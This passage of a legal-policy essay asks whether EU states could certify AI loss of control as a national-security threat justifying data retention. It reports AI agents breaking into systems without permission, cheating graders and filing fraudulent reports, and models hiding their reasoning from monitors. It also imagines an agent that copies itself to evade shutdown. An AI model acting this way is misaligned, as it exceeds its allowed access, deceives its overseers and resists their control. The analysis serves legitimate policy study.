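The closest known case involving an EU member state is milder still. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board without permission, and that the company kept quiet about it for weeks. According to TechRadar, OpenAI replied that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

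There may be worse cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers told EU leaders that AI systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were and where the EU was affected. Until they answer, a member state can hardly say whether, or how often, this has happened on its territory.

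### Whether the operators had lost control

The published incidents meet only half of the definition of loss of control. The agents acted against their operator's wishes, but OpenAI was able to stop them once it knew what they were doing. Often it didn't know, and so couldn't stop them. For example, there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI was aware of the Medicare breach on the day it happened.

A critic would call this bad supervision rather than loss of control, but that description may make the threat easier for a government to certify. The threat test excludes general and permanent risks, whereas a gap in one company's monitoring is specific and could last for months and then end.

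The threat may already have ended. Forlini quotes OpenAI as saying it has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation and now monitors all of those runs for misbehaviour. If these measures work, a judge could infer little about 2027 from the incidents of May and June. But the fraudulent reports of 6 October suggest that the problem persists, and other companies train their models in similar ways. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini also quotes, thinks OpenAI's automated graders had probably rewarded successful cheating, which made more of it likely.

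The numbers are also inconclusive. OpenAI's search for past incidents covered "billions" of runs. If it covered two billion runs and the 19 published cases were the only ones, agents misbehaved this badly about once in 105 million runs. That is rare, but a company that performs billions of runs each year would still see such cases.

Nineteen cases are also too few to show how often one would end in catastrophe. If one in ten did, the chance of seeing 19 without a catastrophe would be 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 per cent, so the record counts against a rate that high. If one in a hundred did, the chance would be 83 per cent, so the record does little to rule out that rate. The calculation also assumes that future agents will resemble those of 2026, which is doubtful. Because the state has to prove the threat, this uncertainty weakens the state's case.

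### Warnings from inside the laboratories

The people who work on the newest models are more worried than the published incidents alone would suggest. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the sources think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

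Researchers often check on a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or produce a cover story for the people monitoring them. If they are right, this bears directly on OpenAI's repairs, because more monitoring would help less than it seems to.

The companies do not dismiss the concern. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Medicare case supports this, since that agent was also internal.

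A court might doubt this evidence because the sources are anonymous and nobody can cross-examine a news story. But employees who say that their company should not sell its best product are speaking against their own financial interest, which usually makes a witness more believable. They are also describing tests that took place, so their opinions have some factual basis. A judge would want to see the test records. She might learn what the tasks were and whether the models had their normal safeguards. She might also learn which of two very different things "impossible to control" meant: that staff couldn't shut a model down, or that it kept cheating after they had told it not to.

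A member state would probably struggle to obtain the records from American companies on its own. The Commission has a better chance, and Uuk reports that its questions also cover the claim that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Detailed answers could provide evidence for what newspapers have reported, if national authorities could see them.

### Scientific assessments and forecasts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred experts wrote with Bengio as chair, is the nearest thing to a shared scientific assessment. Published in February, it found that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities needed for a loss of control that people might be unable to reverse. The systems were improving in relevant ways, such as working unsupervised for long periods, and the experts differed widely on how likely such an outcome was. The finding would therefore count against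 a government that cited the report as evidence of a threat. The government could reply that the report came out before the summer's incidents, but it would then need a newer assessment.

Forecasts of when AI will outperform people at most kinds of work would be no substitute. They are not about loss of control, and an AI system can do damage without reaching that level. The agent in the Medicare portal was nowhere near it. So a forecast would not show that 2027 will be safe if the date is late, or that any particular country is in danger if it is early.

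A sceptic could also doubt that the incidents of 2026 will lead quickly to something that threatens a state. An agent that is very good at breaking into a server might be much worse at surviving for months, because the people hunting for it would adapt.

That doesn't rule the danger out, and a government could reply that its hospitals and power companies are badly prepared for even a short attack. But that weakness becomes a threat only when something is likely to exploit it.

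### What the AI Act recognises

A ministry might prefer to rely on the EU's own legislation. The AI Act places special duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". Such a risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models, be able to spread widely, and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to such things as public health, public security or society as a whole. A code of practice from July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply, goes further and names loss of control. It describes this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories must always assess this risk and three others, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

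So there is official recognition that the danger is real enough to regulate, and even the word "foreseeable" appears. This would help a government answer the objection that loss of control is science fiction, but it is not a finding that any state faces a threat. A developer must look for systemic risk in every model above a certain size, whatever it finds, and the duty is not tied to a particular country or year.

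The definition refers to public security, the lesser ground in data retention law, rather than national security. This is unsurprising, because the Act expressly preserves the member states' responsibility for national security.

Reports of actual incidents would be more useful. The Act requires developers of these models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. These include deaths, serious damage to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Such disruption might well be a concrete circumstance in the sense of the case law, but serious damage to one firm's property clearly would not.

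It is unclear how many incidents will reach the AI Office in this form. The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing. Lawyers disagree about this, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that companies may not have to report future incidents. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about that break-in, but it made no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems, as the Commission confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about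 how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it.

### What the security services have said

British intelligence chiefs have come closer than the AI Act to describing loss of control as a threat. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the domestic service, spoke of "potential future risks" from AI systems that act on their own and might escape human control, according to Holden (2025). He said that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios and that AI might never "mean" harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it.

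This is a rare case of a security service treating a danger without a human enemy as part of its job. But "potential future" is far from "present" and not obviously the same as "foreseeable". A House of Lords Library briefing mentions the speech and concludes that both the likelihood of loss of control and the harm it would do are uncertain.

British intelligence chiefs have since used stronger language. In October 2026 McCallum included the development of AI in his annual account of the threats to Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). Khanna's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) reports that he announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre and said that terrorists were already exploiting AI. In December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, warned of "potentially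 catastrophic risks", according to SecurityWeek's *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026). The Brussels Times' *British intelligence warns about AI and Russia* (2026) reports that she also called for countries to agree on emergency procedures and on the principle that people must stay in control.

Much of this concerns people who misuse AI, and a ministry would have to separate that from loss of control. The same applies to the warning in Euronews' *AI cyber threat 'months, not years' away, intelligence agencies warn* (2026), since a cyber threat can come from hackers with better tools as easily as from a system that nobody controls.

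Britain is also outside the EU, so its services cannot make a finding for a member state. Their statements could still have some value, because Danish agencies regularly draw on what happens abroad. A bigger problem is that a speech is a poor substitute for an assessment. Unlike the Danish agencies' answers to the justice ministry, the British statements give no threat level or time frame for loss of control.

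The table applies the checklist from the Danish and French precedents.

| Item | Evidence on loss of control in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hostile people or states | None |
| Capacity | Shown for breaking into ordinary systems, not for disabling a country's infrastructure or resisting shutdown for long |
| Intention | None in the usual sense, but agents have repeatedly gone beyond their instructions |
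| Recent incidents | Yes, though none with reported harm on a national scale |
| Criminal cases | Unlikely, since hacking offences generally require intent |
| A published assessment by a security agency | British speeches, with no threat level |
| An outlook for the next 12 months | General forecasts of AI progress |

### A certification in outline

Suppose the Danish justice ministry wanted to certify loss of control alone, without terrorism, espionage or ordinary cyberattacks to support it. Using only what was public by early December 2026, it might give these reasons:

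1. In the 12 months from 30 March 2027, AI systems acting without their operators' permission may enter and disrupt Danish networks. The threat is serious, genuine and foreseeable.
2. In 2026 AI agents broke into a government health portal in Australia and a private technology platform, and used a German website without permission. Nobody had told them to.
3. The developer discovered many of its incidents only weeks or months later. There may already have been others in Denmark.
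4. Employees of two leading developers have told a journalist that newer models are hard to control in internal tests.
5. Some evidence points the other way. No known incident has caused serious lasting damage, the developer could stop its agents once it noticed them, and experts disagree about the danger.
6. A more capable agent could disrupt the power grid or the payment system for weeks, on purpose or by accident. This could seriously destabilise the country's economic and social structures.
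7. The ministry will reconsider if independent tests show that developers can reliably detect and stop such agents.

Point 3 is weakest when a judge asks whether the threat is to Denmark. The threat does not have to be unique to one country, since a pandemic that also threatened Sweden would still threaten Denmark. But the ministry has to show how the danger reaches Danish systems, and "there may already have been others" is a guess. The ministry could look for better evidence with little effort. SAMSIK, the Danish civil-security agency, could ask public bodies to search their server logs for the agents' visits, and the ministry could ask the developers which Danish sites their agents had entered. If the search found nothing, the ministry would have to report that too.

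The certification does better on concrete circumstances, at least at first sight, because the incidents are dated and the company responsible has admitted them. But they prove only that agents sometimes enter systems without permission, and the ministry needs to prove a danger that such an agent will do enough damage to destabilise the country. Past attacks are better evidence of future danger in terrorism cases, because a group that has killed people in one city can plainly kill people in another. The fact that an agent copied health statistics does not show that it could bring down a power grid, or that anything in its task would lead it to try.

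Accidental harm is the more plausible route. OpenAI reports that the agents' activity overloaded one of its internal services until it stopped working, although that was not their goal. Something similar could happen to a hospital's network. Only a far larger failure would threaten the country as a whole, and point 6 gives no evidence for its claim that loss of control could cause one. The Danish ministry did not need to show that terrorism could do harm on that scale, but it would need to show this for loss of control.

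The ministry's best argument might come from its own 2022 order, which covered destructive cyberattacks even though its experts saw no current intention to carry one out. The evidence on AI agents is stronger in one respect, because the agents have already acted. An opponent would answer that the 2022 finding also rested on espionage, and that having been generous then doesn't justify being generous again.

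A court that carefully reviewed this certification under paragraph 139 should probably reject it. The court might accept points 2 to 4 as solid grounds for expecting more intrusions, but still hold that the ministry had not connected them to a danger of the required size.

In practice, a ministry would be more likely to add a sentence about uncontrolled agents to its existing finding on cyberattacks. That would be a reasonable description, because network defenders often can't tell at first whether an intruder is a spy or an uncontrolled research agent. A court would then uphold the order because of the threat from espionage.

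### What would change the answer

The most important new evidence would be an agent that its operator had tried and failed to shut down. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) describes an American report warning that such agents could threaten national security, but this is still a forecast. If independent researchers showed in a closed laboratory that existing models could keep themselves running despite determined efforts to stop them, that would be good evidence of capacity. If an agent did this on the open internet, the threat might be present and not merely foreseeable.

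Serious damage in a comparable country would also be strong evidence of a threat, even if the operator stopped the agent afterwards. Danish intelligence already treats Russian sabotage elsewhere in Europe as a reason to expect it in Denmark. If an unauthorised agent had shut down a regional hospital network in the Netherlands for a week, Denmark could argue that its own hospitals used the same software and that developers had not yet fixed the cause.

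A formal assessment by a national agency would supply the most important missing document. It would need to give a threat level, a period and reasons that a judge could check. An agency that had seen the developers' test records could say much more than one that had only read about them in the press. Without new facts, its assessment would only repeat the existing evidence.

Suppose that in May 2027 an AI agent copies itself to rented servers in several countries and its developer can't find all the copies. One copy twice disables the patient records of every hospital in Jutland, and engineers expect it to happen again. The Danish government could point to an event in its own country, a continuing cause and harm to a large part of the population. Nobody ordered the attack, but if hostile intent isn't required, the government would have a strong case for certifying the threat. It could also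 specify that the threat would end when the last copies were removed.

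## Would keeping everyone's data help, and would narrower measures do?

If an AI agent had twice disabled the patient records of every hospital in Jutland, the Danish government could probably certify a threat, but it would still have to justify its response. If it ordered that the phone records of six million people be kept, those records would show who had called whom, but the agent's remaining copies would be on rented servers, making no calls. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, a judge would have to ask whether the records could help and whether a narrower measure would work equally well.

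### The link that the threat supplies

General retention is justified only if the threat establishes a connection between ordinary users' data and the state's aim. In paragraph 137 of *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held, without giving a further reason, that the existence of the threat "is, in itself, capable of establishing that connection".

This can be read as an automatic rule. Once the reviewing judge agrees that the threat exists, everyone's data count as connected with it, and she moves on to the time limit and the safeguards. The words "in itself" support this reading, as does paragraph 139, which does not require the reviewer to ask whether the data will be useful.

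The word "capable" suggests a weaker rule, under which a threat usually establishes the connection but does not when nobody could learn anything about the threat from the data. This reading better explains why a presumption is needed. Nobody can say in advance which of six million phone users is plotting an attack, so the law has to presume a connection or give up on general retention. But an engineer can determine whether call records could locate a computer program, so no presumption is needed on that question.

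The Court has not had to choose between the readings, since phone records can clearly help to find terrorists. The choice may matter less than it seems, because even on the automatic reading, Article 52(1) requires the measure to serve its aim. A connection that exists only in law would not be enough if the data could not help to find anyone.

### How much proof of usefulness judges expect

Judges have so far asked for very little proof that data retention works. In *Škoberne v Slovenia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights wrote that the value of tracing telecommunications had "not been demonstrated by any empirical data", but said it had no doubt of that value. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite this passage in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* and conclude that robust figures on whether retention works are scarce or do not exist. In a 2020 study for the European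 Commission, police forces and prosecutors could not say reliably how many cases had depended on such data, although interviews suggested that the data had sometimes helped indirectly.

The same briefing describes what it calls a first academic study of retention's effect on crime, published in 2026 and covering 11 member states from 2000 to 2019. Crime began to fall at least a year after a country introduced retention, and the effect then grew. The cause appeared to be deterrence rather than more arrests and prosecutions, since people behaved differently when they thought the state was watching.

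That gives slight support to retaining data to fight burglary. It gives less support to retention against threats to national security, because someone prepared to die in an attack is hard to deter. Nothing suggests that retaining call logs would deter an AI agent either. To justify retention against an uncontrolled AI system, a government would have to show that the records help to find or stop it.

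### Phone records and compute records

If the police arrested a man in Odense who had been making a nerve agent with a chatbot's help, his phone records might show who had called him and which remote farm he visited regularly. The police would use those records as they would in any other terrorism case, so the presumption in paragraph 137 works as well here as it does without AI.

AI might even make phone records less useful. An amateur without a chatbot may have to ring a chemist for help, which leaves a record of the call. The more of the chemist's help a chatbot can replace, the fewer such calls there are to find, though the records may still help if the attacker has accomplices for other reasons.

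Compute records would not fill this gap in most cases. Someone who uses a commercial chatbot doesn't rent processors, and the useful evidence is in their account with the company that runs the chatbot. A group that downloads a model leaves compute records if it runs the model on rented chips, but not if it uses a gaming computer.

An uncontrolled system is different because it has to run somewhere, and a capable one needs good processors. Engineers could use records of new accounts, their hours of use and their payment cards to find the surviving copies. If the system had taken over other people's machines, the records would at least identify the owners, who may have seen their bills rise without knowing why. Phone records would help only in unusual cases, such as the system phoning a hospital and pretending to be its IT department, and even then the hospital's own call log would probably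 be enough.

A government would therefore struggle to defend general retention of phone records against loss of control, on either reading of paragraph 137. It could defend keeping compute records much more easily. Loss of control is also the harder danger to certify as a serious threat to national security.

### Targeted retention and quick freezes

In paragraph 168 of *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice of the European Union lists the measures that states may take. Targeted retention and orders to preserve data that a provider already holds, usually called a quick freeze, need no certified threat, even though both cover traffic and location data.

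Governments regard both targeted retention and data freezes as inadequate. The Danish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Future rules on data retention in the European Union* (2025) summarises member states' views, including written contributions from fifteen of them. They said that phone networks are not built to keep data for only one district, that criminals can move elsewhere or borrow an identity, and that a list of convicted people leaves out first-time offenders. A freeze comes after the event, when the data may already be gone. A company that sells unlimited calls may never have stored records of them, because it doesn't need them for billing.

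Targeted retention can also be too broad. According to Berthélémy and Lund, Belgium's geographical criteria cover almost the entire country, so its scheme is targeted only in name. They regret that the Belgian case now before the Court of Justice doesn't concern those criteria, because the Court could otherwise have said how wide a target may be.

The governments' objections are persuasive when the suspect is an unknown plotter, but weaker when an AI agent has broken into a computer system. The victim knows which of its systems the agent entered, and its server logs may show the address the connection came from. The police could ask the cloud company that hosts that address to freeze its records for it. If that company charges by the hour, it has to measure usage, unlike a company that sells unlimited calls.

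The main difficulty is that companies may delete the data before anyone discovers the incident. Australia's government did not learn that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal until 83 days after the event. The Danish Presidency reports that companies keep data for their own purposes for a few days or weeks in some member states, and for three to six months in others. A freeze on the 83rd day would have come long after the data was deleted in the first group of states. It would have preserved the data in the second group, though only just in time where companies keep it for three months.

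Police requests follow a similar timetable. Figures from the Commission's 2011 review of the old directive, which Mildebrath and González Vidal repeat, suggest that about 70 per cent of the data were no more than three months old when the authorities first asked for them, and about 90 per cent were no more than six months old. A government that wanted to keep everyone's data for a full year because of AI would need to explain why six months would not be enough.

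Requiring AI developers to keep their own agents' logs for a year would be a better way to deal with the delay. Most of those logs record what a program did, so the duty would intrude on far fewer people than retention by phone companies. It would also preserve the evidence that investigators of an escaped agent need most. Where an agent works for members of the public, the duty would need careful limits because the logs would contain their requests.

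### Whether a threshold of computing power counts as targeting

An order to keep records only for very large training runs needs no certification if a computing-power threshold is an acceptable criterion for targeted retention. Paragraph 168 mentions only people and places, but some member states correctly told the Danish Presidency of the Council of the EU that the Court had not ruled out other criteria. In *G.D.*, the Court accepted that other objective and non-discriminatory criteria were possible, provided that they establish at least an indirect connection between serious crime and the people whose data the state keeps.

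The threshold is objective and takes no account of nationality or religion. Its connection with serious crime is the weak point, because a judge who applied *G.D.* strictly could find that the size of a training run does not indicate an offence.

The government's best reply is to compare the threshold with targeted retention at airports and railway stations, which the Court allows because those places are vulnerable to serious crime, even though hardly any of the travellers are suspects. A rare disaster could likewise begin with a very large training run. Paragraph 168 also allows targeted retention to protect national security, and it would be strange to require a connection with crime for that purpose. No court has ruled on such a threshold, but a high one would probably survive, particularly because the few customers above it would nearly all be companies.

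A low threshold would be different. The table assumes chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and cost €2 an hour.

| Threshold in operations | Chip-hours | Cost | Who might be above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 7 million | €14 million | A few large developers |
| 10²³ | 69,000 | €140,000 | Start-ups and well-funded university groups |
| 10²¹ | 690 | €1,400 | Doctoral students |
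| 10¹⁹ | 7 | €14 | The schoolteacher in Ghent who rented a chip for eleven hours |

At 10¹⁹ operations, the order would resemble the Belgian map, which is formally targeted but covers nearly everyone. It is hard to say where between the first row and the last the order would stop counting as targeted in law. A judge would probably look at how many customers the order covered and how many of them could plausibly do the harm the government feared.

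The highest threshold is too high to catch anything except the training of new models. An escaped agent that rented eight chips for a month would use 5,760 chip-hours, or about 8 × 10²¹ operations, which is less than a thousandth of that threshold. A gang running a downloaded model might use no more. To catch either of them by volume alone, the state would have to lower the threshold until it also covered the doctoral students.

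The threshold therefore works well for monitoring developers from whom a dangerous new model might escape, but it is nearly useless for finding attackers or stray copies.

### Names, IP addresses and *La Quadrature du Net II*

Investigators looking for small users would do better with names and IP addresses. In the Jutland example, the hospitals' logs might contain the address of a server in Frankfurt. That address would identify a cloud company, whose customer records would identify an account. The account may have been opened with a false name and a stolen card, or the user may have connected through a service such as Tor, which hides where a connection came from. Even then, the company can shut down the server.

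States may keep civil identity data to fight any crime. The Court of Justice was stricter about IP addresses in 2020, because they can be used to track everything a person does online, but it relaxed its position in *La Quadrature du Net II* (C-470/21), decided on 30 April 2024. The case concerned the unlawful sharing of films and music, which few people would consider a serious crime. Hadopi, a French agency, collected the IP addresses of people who did this, obtained their names from internet providers and sent them warnings.

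The Court allowed the system on the basis of how providers store the data. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, explains in *CJEU saved the HADOPI* that keeping IP addresses is not a serious interference if the law rules out precise conclusions about anyone's private life. Providers must keep the addresses strictly apart from customers' identities and from all other traffic and location data, though the authorities can still have an address matched to a name. The Court was also worried that without IP addresses, some online crimes would regularly go unpunished.

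Mildebrath and González Vidal report that specialists disagree about how far the judgment reaches. Some see a reversal of the earlier case law, others a refinement, and others a decision confined to its unusual facts. They also report that Rojszczak nonetheless considers the interference serious, arguing that the Court underestimated the authorities' ability to combine data. They add that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, thinks the reasoning cannot justify wider retention of other revealing data.

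Under the judgment, many investigations involving AI already need no certification. A state may require providers to keep everyone's IP addresses and names, in separate files, to fight ordinary crime, such as breaking into a hospital's computers. The police can open an investigation before they know whether a person or a program was responsible.

### The Advocate General's proposal

Advocate General Szpunar wants to go much further. His opinion of 3 September 2026 in *Académie Fiscale and Others* (C-661/24) concerns a 2022 Belgian law that replaced rules the Belgian Constitutional Court had struck down. The questions that court has now referred, published on EUR-Lex, include whether operators may keep data for 4 or 12 months to detect fraud and protect their networks, and whether they may keep location data for longer after a specific incident.

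Szpunar considers several of the Belgian rules unlawful. But according to the press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union, he thinks states could order general retention of traffic and location data for any of the purposes in the ePrivacy Directive, including fighting crime. Retention would have to stay within what is strictly necessary, and for the whole storage period providers would have to keep the categories of data in watertight separation and prevent their combined use. The Belgian law fails partly because it doesn't require this separation, and Irish law might fail too. *AG Opinion flags new data retention compliance risks for Irish telecoms*, a note by the law firm Matheson, says that the Irish Act requires security measures and restricts access but does not require different kinds of data to be stored separately.

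His reasons are partly practical. Under the case law since 2020, a provider may have to keep one set of data for national security, another for serious crime and a third for ordinary crime, which makes leaks and misuse more likely. He has also persuaded the Court before. In the Hadopi case, he proposed wider conditions for keeping IP addresses, and the Court then relaxed its rules. EDRi's *A complete U-turn in jurisprudence* criticised his proposal.

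Berthélémy and Lund urge the Court not to follow him this time. They accept that the rules have become complicated, but they blame the exceptions the Court itself has added, and they object to simplifying the rules by lowering the level of protection. They point out that the Commission and the member states have argued since 2014 that retaining data to fight crime should be allowed with enough safeguards, and that the Court has consistently refused.

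A further weakness of Szpunar's proposal is that location data can be revealing on their own, whereas an IP address reveals little once a provider has separated it from everything else. A file containing only one phone's positions may still show where the owner sleeps, which school she works at and when she was in hospital, and in a small town that is enough to identify her. Providers would have to break the location file into much smaller pieces for separation to achieve what it does for IP addresses.

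France and Denmark already keep everyone's traffic data year after year on national security grounds. A rule that openly allowed retention but required the data to be separated might protect people better than a strict rule with a permanent exception.

The judges began deliberating in September, and the Court had not yet ruled when Berthélémy and Lund wrote on 20 November 2026.

### What would remain of the AI question

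If the judges adopt the opinion, most of the argument about certifying AI would no longer matter in practice. A government could have everyone's phone records kept to fight crime, including AI-assisted poisonings and cyberattacks, without having to show that these crimes threaten the state.

The effect would be even greater for cases where humans lose control of an AI. The ePrivacy Directive also lists public security as a purpose for retaining data, and an AI agent that disables hospitals endangers public security whether or not a person meant it to. The dispute over whether a threat to national security needs a hostile human would then hardly matter for retention. The government would still have to explain how phone records help against a computer program, since the opinion still requires retention to be strictly necessary.

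The same reasoning would probably extend to compute records, because the Court has also applied its findings on communications data to hosting companies. Investigators who already have a server's address can follow it from one file to the next even if the records are kept separate. But an analyst who wants to notice a suspicious customer before anything happens has to look at identity, payments and hours of use together, which separation prevents.

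A government would still need a certification if it wanted the data in combined form. It would probably also need one to scan all users' data automatically, which the Court allows only for national security. A security service would most want these measures if it feared an attack by people it could not identify. If the Court rejects the opinion, a government will need a certification for everything that requires one today.

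### The Commission's plans

New legislation could change the question before another judgment does. The Commission planned to finish its impact assessment in the first quarter of 2026 and, if the results supported a new law, to propose one by the end of June. In July, González Vidal and Mildebrath reported that the results were still unpublished and that a proposal had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations.

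The governments want the law to cover a wide range of services. According to the Danish Presidency of the Council of the EU, they suggested covering services including hosting, file sharing and cloud storage, though processor rental is not on the list. Microsoft argued that companies serving other businesses might need an exemption where the duties would be disproportionate. Such an exemption could exclude much of the market for AI chips.

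Most member states also want national security left out of the new law. Leaving it out would not by itself free them from the threat test, because the Court derived that test from the ePrivacy Directive and the Charter. Mildebrath and González Vidal explain that the states might try to exclude national security from that directive and from data protection law. If they succeeded, a government could perhaps order retention because of AI without having to certify a threat under EU law. The European Court of Human Rights could still review the order, and some scholars think the Court of Justice could as well, on the ground that mass retention restricts free movement within the single market.

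### What authorities can already demand

The e-Evidence Regulation lets judicial authorities in one member state send orders directly to a service provider's representative in another. CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* reports that the regulation has applied since 18 August 2026 and covers communications services and some cloud services, wherever their servers are. A provider generally has ten days to hand over data, or eight hours in an emergency. The authorities can also order it to preserve data, which amounts to a cross-border quick freeze.

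These orders are useful after an attack. A French judge investigating a break-in could obtain the customer file from a cloud company in Dublin the same day if lives were at risk. But the regulation applies only to criminal investigations and doesn't require companies to store anything in advance. It may also not cover a developer's internal experiments, because it concerns services that store or process data for users, and in an experiment the developer is its own user.

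The AI Act fills part of that gap. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training, including the computing power used and the time taken, and to give this information to the AI Office on request. The Commission can demand further information, test a model itself and, since August 2026, fine a company that refuses. If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the market. For the largest training runs, the Commission can therefore obtain much of what a government would want from a cloud company's records, without anyone storing data about ordinary customers.

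However, the Commission holds these powers, not national security services. The powers may not cover unreleased models, and they cannot help find an unknown person who has rented eight chips, because they apply only to developers.

In the Jutland example, the Commission could ask the developer for its test records and order it to withdraw the model. The Danish police would need the cloud companies' customer files quickly, but could not use the eight-hour procedure because Denmark is not bound by the e-Evidence Regulation. They would have to rely on voluntary help from the companies or on slower channels between national authorities, and general retention of Danish phone records would not speed up either.
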